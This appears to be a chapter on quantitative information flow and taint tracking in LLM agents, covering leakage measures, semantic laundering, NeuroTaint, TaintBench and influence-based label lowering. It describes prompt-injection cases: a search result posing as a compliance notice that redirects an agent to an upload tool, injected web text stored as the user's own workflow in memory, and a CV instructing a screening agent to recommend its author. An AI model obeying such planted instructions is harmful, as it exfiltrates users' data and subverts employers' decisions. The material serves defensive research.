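The agent systems described so far all treat a flow as either present or absent. Quantitative information flow instead measures, in bits, how much an output reveals about an input.

One attraction of quantitative information flow theory is that it can tolerate small leaks. Noninterference forbids two that Smith describes in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009): a password checker reveals something about the password whenever it rejects a wrong guess, and an election has to publish a tally that depends on secret votes.

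### Uncertainty before and after an output

Suppose a medical record holds one of 1,024 equally likely diagnoses, and an observer who has not seen the record wants to know which. Shannon entropy measures the observer's uncertainty. For a secret X whose possible values x have probabilities P(x), it is

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂ (1/P(x))

For the diagnoses, this is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, would identify the right one.

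When the observer sees an output Y, some diagnoses may become less likely or impossible. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains, with each possible output weighted by its probability. The leak is the difference:

Shannon leakage = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Smith prefers a measure based on whether an attacker could guess the secret in one try. He calls the probability of a correct guess the vulnerability, V. Before any output, the attacker's best guess is the likeliest value, so V(X) is the largest P(x). After an output, the average probability of a correct guess is

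V(X | Y) = Σ P(y) × max P(x | y)

where the sum covers every possible output y, and the maximum covers every secret value x. Then

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (V(X | Y) / V(X))

One bit of min-entropy leakage means that the attacker's chance of guessing correctly has doubled.

A language model that reads the record could output an answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the diagnoses evenly, the name of one of 16 equal categories, or a verbatim quotation.

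| Output | Diagnoses that still fit | Chance of a correct guess | Leakage by either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 0 bits |
| Yes or no | 512 | 1 in 512 | 1 bit |
| Category | 64 | 1 in 64 | 4 bits |
| Quotation | 1 | certain | 10 bits |

Under Denning's join rule, all three outputs have the label {medical}.

The two measures agree here because the diagnoses are equally likely and each kind of output divides them evenly. Smith proves that if all values of a secret are equally likely and the program makes no random choices, the min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Here the numbers of possible outputs are 2, 16 and 1,024.

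### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose one model quotes the diagnosis if it is one of 128 particular conditions and otherwise replies "no comment". Another model always names which of four equal categories the diagnosis falls into.

| Model | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes 128 diagnoses, withholds the rest | 1.4 bits | 7.0 bits | 12.6% |
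| Always names one of four categories | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.4% |

The model that names categories leaks more by Shannon's measure, but an attacker is about 32 times as likely to guess correctly with the other model. That model's average leakage is low because seven in eight of its replies are "no comment", which reveals very little. Smith uses a similar pair of programs to argue that Shannon entropy gives poor security guarantees.

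Min-entropy also misses some differences. A model that always narrows the diagnosis to eight possibilities leaks 7 bits too, and gives the attacker a one-in-eight chance. If the attacker can guess several times, this model is worse than one that quotes 128 diagnoses and withholds the rest. If a wrong guess raises an alarm, the quotations may be worse, because the attacker knows when a guess is safe. Smith takes such cases as a sign that it is hard to describe every threat with a single number. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* reports a long-standing debate over the relative merits of the two measures.

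### Denning's 1982 definition of a flow

Denning had already given an entropy-based definition of flow in her 1982 textbook, *Cryptography and Data Security*. A sequence of commands causes a flow from x to y if the new value of y, written y′, reduces the uncertainty about the original value of x:

H(x | y′) < H(x | y)

An assignment and a conditional can transfer different amounts of information. If x is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15, `y := x` transfers 4 bits. If y starts at 0, `if x >= 8 then y := 1` transfers 1 bit. If x is already known, neither statement transfers anything.

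Denning also defines channel capacity as the most information that the commands could transfer from x to y under any probability distribution of x. If n bits are enough to store y, the capacity is at most n bits.

Her definition leaves out some flows that the join rule counts. One example is `z := x xor y`, where xor compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If x and y are independent random numbers from 0 to 15, z depends on both, but someone who sees only z learns nothing about x because every value of x is still equally likely. By her definition, there is therefore no flow from x to z. Denning points out that this is a Vernam cipher with y as the key. Anyone who has both z and y can work out all 4 bits of x, although y alone also reveals nothing about x.

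The textbook's enforcement mechanisms still compare security classes without measuring how much information flows. Like the 1977 compiler, they check every operation that could cause a flow, because checking only the flows that actually occur is much harder.

### Measuring a language model's answers

A language model's output is partly random, so to calculate the leakage we need the probability of each possible answer for each possible record. Suppose the model answers the evenly split yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the diagnosis. Both measures of leakage then fall from 1 bit, Shannon leakage to 0.53 bits and min-entropy leakage to 0.85 bits.

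For free text, these probabilities are very hard to obtain. A hospital would have to put each of the 1,024 diagnoses into the record, run the model many times on each version, and estimate the probability of every possible reply. A real record also contains much more than a diagnosis, and nobody knows how likely each possible record is.

Channel capacity avoids these problems, but the limit it gives is useful only for very restricted answers. If the surrounding software accepts only "yes" or "no", the reply carries at most 1 bit, whatever the model does. A reply of 200 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry about 3,300 bits, so the limit does not rule out a reply containing the whole diagnosis.

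*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* nevertheless proposes "soft" labels based on such measurements. A reply might then have the label "1 bit medical, 4 bits financial" instead of {medical, financial}.

### Five levels from absent to verbatim

A coarser method is to compare each input with the output and classify what happened to the input. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the values that ordinary programs insert into prompts, using five levels that each contain several more specific labels. The percentages below are shares of all the pairs of inserted value and output in the study.

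| Level | Example | Commonest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "GDP of France" reappears word for word | keyword echo 41.2%, insertion into a template 9.9% |
| Same meaning | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" | paraphrase 14.4%, change of persona 2.3% |
| Compressed | a 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary | general summary 5.0% |
| Signal only | a product review becomes the score "4" | number 5.8%, category 4.7%, yes or no 3.8% |
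| Absent | "You are a helpful assistant" leaves no trace | ignored 13.2%, missing context 1.5% |

The taxonomy also records whether the output is ordinary language, a structured format such as a table, or something a computer can execute, such as program code or a database query. A paraphrase is usually harmless in prose, but in a database query it could let an attacker change what the database does.

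To build the taxonomy, Xu and colleagues started from a published collection of Python files that call language models. GPT-5.2 Thinking found the calls and guessed a plausible value for each variable part of the prompts, and GPT-5.2 answered the completed prompts. This gave 9,083 pairs from 4,154 files. Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from theory, added nine after reviewing 200 pairs, and found no new ones in a second round.

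GPT-5.2 Thinking then labelled every pair. In a sample of 200, the two researchers agreed at a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.82. This is good evidence that the labels are clear. The frequencies are less certain, because a model invented the inserted values.

Nearly half of the values have more than one label, and some labels, such as the expansion of an input into new content (38.2%), can belong to several levels. Adding the percentages therefore does not give a total for each level. The only clear division is between the 15.4% of values that the model ignored, could not use or refused to act on, and the rest, which left some trace. The share of unused inputs in *Sightline* was slightly lower.

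The levels come from quantitative information flow, but they do not correspond to bit counts. A verbatim diagnosis and an accurate Finnish translation both carry 10 bits, yet they are on different levels. The yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and the category carries 4, yet both are signals.

### Taint propagation and program slicing

Taint analysis follows marked data through a program from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, where it could do harm. At a model call, the analysis must determine whether the model's output should stay marked. To test whether the taxonomy helps, Xu and colleagues chose 500 files at random and kept the 62 that contained a dangerous sink, such as a function that runs text as code. Three reviewers considered 353 combinations of an inserted value and a sink. They judged that in 110 of these, an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached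 the sink.

In the table below, precision is the share of reported flows that are real, and recall is the share of real flows that the method reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 0.475 |
| Taxonomy labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% | 0.512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 0.779 |
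| The same, with taxonomy labels added | 89.7% | 70.9% | 0.792 |
| Taxonomy filter, then Claude reads the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 0.923 |

The most accurate method first discards every value that the model only ignored, could not use or refused to act on. For the remaining pairs, Claude reads the program and decides whether the model's output can reach the sink.

It is unclear how much the filter contributed to this success. It discarded only 41 pairs, two of them wrongly, and Xu and colleagues did not test the second step without it. Their counts imply that the second step alone could have had an F1 between 0.78 and 0.93. The filter also treats all values that left a trace alike, so a quotation, a summary and a score all remain tainted, as they would in Denning's model.

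For these values, the form of the output predicted danger better than the level did. Values that the model turned into program code reached the sink in 20 of 21 pairs, compared with 14 of 88 for paraphrased values and 4 of 11 for values reduced to a yes-or-no decision. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that a value is safer when less of it survives.

Xu and colleagues also applied the taxonomy to program slicing. A backward slice contains all the lines of a program that can affect a chosen point, in this case a model call. They removed the lines that only computed values with no visible effect on the output. This shortened 26 of the 295 slices by an average of 15%, which is an average reduction of 1.3% across all 295. Most of the files had nothing to remove, because every inserted value had some visible effect on the output.

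Both applications depend on the "absent" level being correct, but a value can affect an output without leaving a trace that a reader would notice. One of the filter's mistakes involved instructions that subtly changed the style of the code the model wrote. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) reports a stronger effect. Models were given a secret number, told to protect it, and asked for harmless text on unrelated subjects. They refused to reveal the number when asked directly, but a decoder trained on a model's outputs could often recover it from that text. In the worst case, the uncertainty about a two-digit number fell from 6.64 bits to 0.54.

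### The case for yes-or-no labels

A leak of one bit can disclose an entire secret. Whether two companies will merge is at most 1 bit of information, so a yes-or-no answer reveals all of it. Shannon leakage is an average over the possible answers, so it can be small even when one of them discloses the whole secret. Suppose a patient's record contains one of 1,024 equally likely diagnoses, and someone asks whether it is HIV. The Shannon leakage is only 0.011 bits because the answer is almost always no, but a yes reveals all 10 bits.

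Small leaks also add up at different rates. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers identify the diagnosis, because each one halves the possibilities, but ten wrong guesses at a password with 1,024 possible values leave 1,014 of them. Smith notes that either kind of question, asked once, has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit, so the leakage from one answer does not show how quickly a series of answers will expose the secret. Adding separate amounts can also give too low a total. In the xor example, two outputs that each leak 0 bits leak 4 bits together. A system that tracked amounts would therefore also have to track how all its earlier outputs were related. Yes-or-no labels avoid this need, because any combination of secret outputs is labeled secret.

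The number of bits that flow does not measure harm. Hunt and colleagues quote Claude Shannon's 1953 remark that two sources with the same entropy "certainly" do not produce the same information. Knowing whether a diagnosis has an odd number in the hospital's catalogue and knowing whether the disease is infectious may each amount to 1 bit, but an employer would care only about the second.

Shannon proposed comparing outputs by what they reveal. Each kind of output divides the possible secrets into groups, and an observer cannot tell apart the secrets within a group. One output reveals at least as much as another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. These divisions form a lattice, but many pairs in it cannot be ranked because neither output reveals everything the other does. If each of the 16 categories contains both infectious and non-infectious diseases, the 4-bit category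 does not reveal whether the patient is infectious, while a 1-bit answer to that question does.

When deciding whether to release a result, it is more useful to know how much information it leaks than only whether it leaks any. Smith considers an election in which each voter picks one of two candidates at random. With six voters, publishing the tally raises the chance of guessing every vote correctly from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64. With 20 voters, the chance after publication is only about 1 in 50,000. Both tallies depend on secret votes, so the join rule gives them the same label.

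## Rewritten content and influence on decisions

A tracker can avoid the join rule's over-labelling by searching a model's output for the secret and keeping the label only if it finds a match. Such a tracker would release the unrelated note that Dick's model might write to Harry, but it would also release the reworded summary and the one-word answer about Tom's plans.

### Semantic laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this loss of labels semantic laundering. Let T(t) be the set of security labels on a text t, and let φ be a language model's summary, paraphrase or translation of it. Laundering occurs when

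T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

so the new text has lost at least one label even though it preserves the meaning.

Their example is a company whose research department has a secret project called Titan, covered by a non-disclosure agreement. The department's agent records a bug fix in an internal log. The marketing department's agent, which has instructions to keep customers informed, receives the log and mentions the fix in an email to customers. Each agent follows its own department's rules, and nothing tells the marketing agent that Titan is secret. Wu and Gong then trace a similar log entry through two rewrites:

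| Text | Search for "Titan" | Label under the join rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" | match | NDA: Titan |
| "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" | no match | NDA: Titan |
| "Improved login security" | no match | NDA: Titan |

Semantic laundering defeats content matching. A keyword search, for example, loses the label the first time the text is rewritten. Denning's join rule keeps the label through every rewrite because the rule does not depend on the wording.

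Wu and Gong prove that if a system attaches labels to the sources of a text and takes the union whenever it combines texts, the result may have too many labels but never too few. When the labels are sets, this union is Denning's join. Their system, Distributed Sentinel, passes the labels from agent to agent in signed tokens. It had an F1 of 0.95 on their benchmark of 200 scenarios, and 0.53 without the tokens.

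The last row of the table also shows a drawback of the join rule. "Improved login security" reveals neither the project's name nor its existence, and the company might be happy to publish it, but the rule still blocks it. Wu and Gong accept such false blocks to avoid missing any violations.

In other cases a rewrite removes every telltale word and still reveals the secret. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested 20 prompts that identified someone through context, such as a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. After software removed the names, a small language model acting as judge could still identify the person or organisation in 19 of them. After another model rephrased the prompts, the judge succeeded in all 20. Rephrasing failed because the relationships that identified the person were also what the prompt was about. That reason is general, although the sample is small. Huang, Wu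 and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, similarly find that exact matching underestimates how much useful private information an attacker can extract from agents.

A tracker that compares meanings instead of words can catch many paraphrases. But an answer of "yes" does not resemble the document that influenced it, so comparing the two texts will not connect the answer to its source.

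### Influence on which tool an agent calls

A document can also affect an agent's actions without contributing any text to them. This corresponds to an implicit flow in Denning's model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and normally passes the results to a tool that runs code. An attacker plants a search result disguised as a compliance notice requiring all results to be sent first to an outside address through an upload tool. The agent calls the upload tool instead of running the code.

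Cai and colleagues present this as an attack that leaves no data in the tool call, but the call in their example includes the attacker's web address, which a text search could find. An upload tool with a fixed destination would be a clearer example. The call would contain only the user's own research, even though the attacker's page had determined which tool ran.

In an ordinary program, the program-counter label covers this kind of influence. The same method works for an agent if its plan is written out in advance. In *SPA*, every decision is a separate step with a condition and two branches. The checker joins the condition's label to the label of every step in both branches, since it cannot determine which branch will run.

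When an agent picks its next tool after reading a web page, the model makes the choice inside its network. No line of the program tests the page, and there is no record of what the agent would have done otherwise. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, calls full tracking of implicit flows impractical for this reason.

A system can protect integrity without finding the branch. In the basic agent that Costa and colleagues describe, one untrusted page in the context makes every later tool request untrusted. This in effect treats the whole context as the condition of one large `if` statement that contains everything the agent does next. The redirected upload is therefore marked untrusted, but so are the calls the agent would have made anyway. To tell them apart, a tracker has to work out what the agent would have done without the page.

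### Flow through stored memory

Many agents save notes in one session and read them in another. In Denning's model, a saved note is an object like any file, so the ordinary rules cover both saving and reading it.

Labels often exist only while the software is running. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential forecast that revenue from Project Atlas will reach $84.6 million. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the figure. A tracker that started with the second session would treat the note as the agent's own and have no record that the figure was confidential.

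Agents also tend to condense what they save, and this rewriting can misstate where the content came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The model that writes the agent's memory may record this as the user's own workflow, with no mention of the web page, which gives the agent reason to trust the note in a later session.

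In synthetic tests with notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93% of attacks succeeded. A prompt-injection filter made no difference because condensing the text had removed the suspicious wording. A broader content filter reduced the success rate to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions.

Xu and colleagues have the platform record the source of each note in a separate field that the model cannot change. They rank sources by trust, from unknown sources, through web pages and tools, up to instructions the user has confirmed and the system itself. A claim in a note gets no more authority than its least trusted source. This limit is the greatest lower bound of the sources' integrity classes. Sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires the user's recorded confirmation. No unauthorised high-risk action passed this check in their tests, provided that the platform had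 recorded the sources, confirmations and risks correctly.

Stored labels can cause label creep too. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that joining all the labels in a session would make most of an agent's memory both secret and untrusted, so it labels each entry separately. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) also gives each entry a permanent label, but a session that retrieves a tainted entry stays tainted until it ends. This restriction supports a proof that an attacker cannot plant an entry by email in one session and use it to trigger a protected tool in another. In *PerMIT* (2026), an untrusted entry never becomes trusted, but if the user reviews and confirms it, the system writes a new, trusted copy.

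An agent that keeps the labels can still find its old results. When a later request needed an earlier result that was available, *SPA* retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with its flow checks on and 95.4% with them off.

Labels become less durable when they depend on an estimate of influence. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which stored notes contributed to each new one and gives every link a weight. An untrusted label passes along a link only if the weight is above a threshold. In one test, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each further rewrite multiplies the weight by 0.7. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four steps and disappears at the fifth, when the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. Ouyang and Hou conclude that an agent that may rewrite its notes five times needs a threshold of 0.1 or less. Denning's join has no threshold, so the label would survive any number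 of rewrites.

### How NeuroTaint searches for flows

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to detect rewritten content, influence on tool choice and flow through memory. It works from the log of an agent's run, which includes tool calls, memory operations and the model's written reasoning. A policy file lists which tools are sources, such as web search, and which are sinks, such as sending email.

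NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph from the log. Each tool call is a node, and the links between nodes carry labels that identify the original source. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the note. In the Atlas example, this connects the report to the forecast from three days earlier. The graph shows which sources might have affected a given sink, but not whether any of them did.

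NeuroTaint then compares each source with the arguments of the sink call, starting with the cheapest method:

1. It looks for a random code that it attached to the source's text when the agent first received it. This finds only copies that include the code.
2. It measures the overlap in wording. The score is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps, divided by the length of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 normally counts as a match.
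3. It compares meanings. A small neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
4. It repeats the comparison of meanings with short pieces of the source, because one hostile sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long web page.

For a source s and an argument a with embeddings e(s) and e(a), the similarity in the third step is

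e(s) · e(a) / (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(a)‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The usual threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory or a document store.

If none of these comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's call. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the agent would not have, according to the model, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow. In the poisoned search example, the model judges whether the agent would have used the upload tool after an ordinary search.

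Like Cohen's strong dependency, the test checks whether changing one input changes the result. But strong dependency covers every possible value of the input, whereas NeuroTaint tries one replacement and relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a more direct method, which reruns the agent from the changed step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

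NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of redundant sources. Suppose two web pages both contain instructions to upload the agent's results, and either page would have been enough. When one page is replaced, the agent still follows the other, so neither appears to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each step over all the orders in which the steps could be added. The two pages would then share the responsibility equally.

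NeuroTaint also misses influence that keeps an agent from acting, because it runs its tests only when the agent calls a sink. For example, a web page might persuade an agent that a suspicious payment is routine, so the agent sends no fraud alert and no test runs. Fenton's program from the 1970s leaked a secret in much the same way, through an assignment that did not run.

Influence is also not evidence of an attack. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list, replacing the list with neutral text would remove every resulting tool call, including the legitimate ones. *AttriGuard* (2026) therefore tries to weaken only the instructions in the text an agent has read, then checks whether the agent still proposes the same call. *CausalArmor* (2026) compares the influence of untrusted text with that of the user's request, and intervenes when the untrusted text dominates. Influence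 does not show that an action was justified, either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Results on TaintBench

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. In half of the scenarios, content from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. In the other half it is not, though a source and a sink may both be present. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini and ran each scenario five times. A scenario counted as detected if the tracker flagged it in at least three runs.

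NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%, for an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a version of FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios of each type the two systems flagged. A perfect detector would flag every scenario in the first six types and none in the last three.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
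| Text spread over several fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the tool call | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other flows | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| No flow, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, but facts the model may already know | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| No flow, other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint most often missed texts that had been reworded over several steps, as in the Titan example. It did well on influence and memory, the two types that are hardest to detect by comparing texts within one session.

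NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output was merely on the same topic as the source. These make up only 7% of the scenarios without a flow, but a research assistant's reports are nearly always on the same topic as the pages it has read. NeuroTaint's precision in ordinary use could be much lower than its overall precision across the scenarios.

The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence about the join rule. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block actions that break a policy, whereas TaintBench scores the detection of flows. Cai and colleagues' version treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow, which explains most of its 106 false alarms. Its 92 misses are harder to attribute to the design. A system that applied the join rule to a basic agent would have flagged all 40 cases of influence, not 17. FIDES flagged nothing on four of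 the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses and may be due to how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had an F1 of 0.667, higher than the FIDES baseline.

Cai and colleagues also wrote TaintBench themselves, around the types of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. On two older benchmarks, which test whether an agent did something unsafe, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost equally. On the basic version of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.994 and FIDES had 0.993, and both scored 0.760 on a selection of cases from ToolEmu. These benchmarks do not label flows, so they cannot confirm NeuroTaint's advantage on TaintBench.

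The TaintBench labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, which is not always what the agent did. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the stronger model, which sometimes ignored the attacker's text or refused to act on it. In those runs there may have been no flow to detect, but the benchmark still counted a miss.

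NeuroTaint makes its decisions after the run and takes an average of 0.25 seconds per step. Its graph shows which source led to which action, which is useful in an investigation, but it runs too late to stop the agent from sending an email. AttriGuard makes its comparison before each tool call and can reject the call, but it has to run the agent's model a second time at every step.

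## Working out which inputs an output used

NeuroTaint and AttriGuard look for influence to catch attacks. Evidence that an input had no influence would also be useful, because a system could then leave that input's label off the result. For example, the assistant has read a customer's website, an internal note about prices and a confidential record of debts. If a system could establish that the assistant's answer only repeated the opening hours from the website, it could label the answer public.

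If the context contains texts with classes D₁, …, Dₙ, and S is the set of texts that the output used, influence-based propagation gives the output the class

⊕ Dᵢ, for every text i in S

This class is never higher than the full join, but S is hard to find. Including a text that had no influence on the output causes label creep, and omitting an influential one can release a secret. Researchers have tried to find S by removing inputs, measuring how sensitive the output is to each one, and recording the model's attention.

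### Searching for a lower label

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have written the same answer from fewer documents. Suppose a model receives a request x and a set of documents C, and writes an answer y. Let L be the join of all the documents' labels and L′ a lower label. The documents whose labels may flow to L′ form a smaller set, C′. The label L′ is λ-similar to L if

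U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

U measures how well the model predicts y, and λ is the largest drop in U that the system allows. Siddiqui and colleagues use negative perplexity for U. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens of y, so it is close to 1 when those probabilities are high. The condition therefore allows perplexity to rise by at most λ when the model no longer has the documents above L′.

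The search begins at the full join and tests the labels directly below it. If one of them is λ-similar, the search continues downward from there, and it stops where no lower label passes. With invented probabilities and λ = 0.2, the answer about opening hours might give these results:

| Label tested | Documents left | Mean token probability | Perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidential, untrusted | all three | 0.80 | 1.25 | |
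| confidential, trusted | price note, debt record | 0.20 | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| internal, untrusted | website, price note | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.02 |
| internal, trusted | price note | 0.20 | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| public, untrusted | website | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| public, trusted | none | 0.20 | 5.00 | 3.75 |

The lowest label that passes is public and untrusted. The website has to stay, so the answer cannot become trusted.

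Sometimes there is more than one lowest label. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A has both facts about the first person, B has one fact about the second and C has the other, and D has both facts about the second. The model can answer from A, B and C or from A and D. If each document has its own label, neither combination's label is below the other's, so the search returns both and the application chooses.

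Testing every subset of the documents would take far too long, but the search needs at most one test per label. With two labels, such as public and secret, it needs a single test. In the worst case, when every document has its own label, the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of documents.

Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds all the lowest λ-similar labels if adding documents never makes the model worse at predicting the answer. Real models do not always meet this condition, because irrelevant text can worsen their predictions. The search may then stop too early and return a label higher than necessary.

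### Why the system writes the answer again

After choosing a label, the system discards the original answer. It runs the model again on the permitted documents alone and returns the new answer with the lower label.

This step is necessary because the λ-similarity test shows only that the permitted documents make the original answer likely. Suppose the model could write either "The office opens at nine" or "Opening time is nine". Both are likely given the website, so either would pass. But the model chose between them after reading the debt record, so a prompt injection could have made it use one wording if the customer is in debt and the other if not. The new answer cannot contain such a signal because the model writes it without reading the record.

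Regeneration therefore applies the ordinary join rule to a smaller context. A mistake in the search can make the new answer worse or incomplete, but it cannot add text from a forbidden document. Siddiqui and colleagues compare the method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

The choice of label can still leak a little information. The search reads the full context, so the label it picks may depend on the debt record. If the assistant publishes an answer whenever the label is public, the appearance of an answer could reveal something about the debts. Denning described a similar leak in systems that change an object's class while a program runs. With k possible labels, the choice reveals at most log₂ k bits per call.

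If the required label is known in advance, a system can avoid this leak and skip the search by retrieving only documents at or below that label. The search is more useful when nobody yet knows where the answer will go, as with an email that someone may later forward.

### Results of the label search

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search with Llama-2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, which are several years old. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, giving 16,384 possible combinations. With either model, the search found exactly the right set of lowest labels in 86% of cases. When they instead asked the models which documents had mattered, the smaller one was right in 2% of cases and the larger in 13%.

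They also used questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, and 40 short conversations in which an assistant calls a search tool. The table shows how often the search lowered the label when it could be lowered, and how many of its reductions dropped a label that the reference answer needed.

| Test | Model | Labels lowered | Reductions that went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7B | 57% | 23% |
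| News articles | 70B | 39% | 19% |
| Assistant conversations | 7B | 85% | 6% |
| Assistant conversations | 70B | 95% | 10% |

Regenerating the answer kept reductions that went too far from releasing anything, but those reductions could still change the answer. In the 20 of 40 conversations where a lower label was possible, the new answers were as close to the reference as the original ones. The percentages for these conversations are rough because there were so few of them.

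The method also lets trusted sources endorse information. If an untrusted website recommends a command and the university's IT department later repeats the advice, the model can produce the answer from the department's page alone, so the answer becomes trusted. An attacker can add distracting untrusted text that keeps the search from finding a lower label, which makes the system less useful but not less secure.

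### Content that appears twice

A method that needs less computation removes one input at a time and checks whether the original answer becomes less likely. If it does not, the system drops that input's label and keeps the answer. This leave-one-out test fails when two inputs contain the same content.

Suppose the debt record and a confidential email both contain the figure €40,000, and the assistant repeats it. If the system removes either input, the model can still find the figure in the other. Each input therefore appears unused, so the system drops both labels and releases the figure. Xu and colleagues prove in *Sightline* that if a prompt contains two or more interchangeable copies of some content, removing a single copy has no effect.

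They also measured the problem by adding copies of a value to prompts and checking whether each method ranked the original value above an unrelated piece of text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Leave-one-out removal was right 93% to 97% of the time without extra copies, depending on the model, and 54% to 69% with two extra copies.

The label search avoids this mistake because it removes everything above a label at once. Testing the label "internal" removes both the record and the email, which makes the answer unlikely. If the record is labelled {finance} and the email {legal}, the search can return either label, and regeneration makes either choice safe.

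### GIF: perturbing part of the input

Removal requires extra runs of the model for every input or label. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much the output would change if part of the input changed very slightly.

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed slightly even though the token itself cannot. GIF defines the flow from a span of text, such as a sentence in an email, to the next token Y using hypothetical random noise U, which is added to the span's embeddings while the rest of the prompt stays the same. The noise has a normal distribution with variance τ. The flow is the mutual information between U and Y, which is the number of bits that Y reveals about the noise.

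Calculating this exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. GIF replaces the model with a simpler channel that behaves almost identically when the noise is small:

Y′ = AU + N

Here N is standard normal noise and A is a matrix that describes how strongly the model's output responds to each change in the embeddings. The mutual information of this channel has an exact formula:

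½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

In this formula, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. If the output responds to the span in several independent directions with strengths s₁, s₂, …, the formula becomes

½ [log(1 + τs₁) + log(1 + τs₂) + …]

With logarithms to base 2, a direction with τs = 3 contributes 1 bit and one with τs = 15 contributes 2 bits. If the output does not respond to a direction, that direction contributes 0 bits.

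Štorek and colleagues illustrate GIF with an agent that screens job applicants. The employer's instructions require five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant regardless and offer a salary of $200,000, which the agent follows. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the injected instruction, 27 bits to the employer's instructions and 16 bits to the remaining text. A policy could block the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it more than the employer's instructions did.

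Unlike the 10 bits of a medical diagnosis, these bits measure what the output reveals about imaginary noise, so a reader of the recommendation does not learn 82 bits about the CV. The figures are more useful for comparing parts of one prompt than for judging how much of a secret has leaked.

### The local bound and the benchmark results

The main theorem about GIF states that, as the noise becomes very small,

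I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) + o(τ)

The left side is the true mutual information, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For sufficiently small changes, the formula can therefore underestimate the flow by no more than this error.

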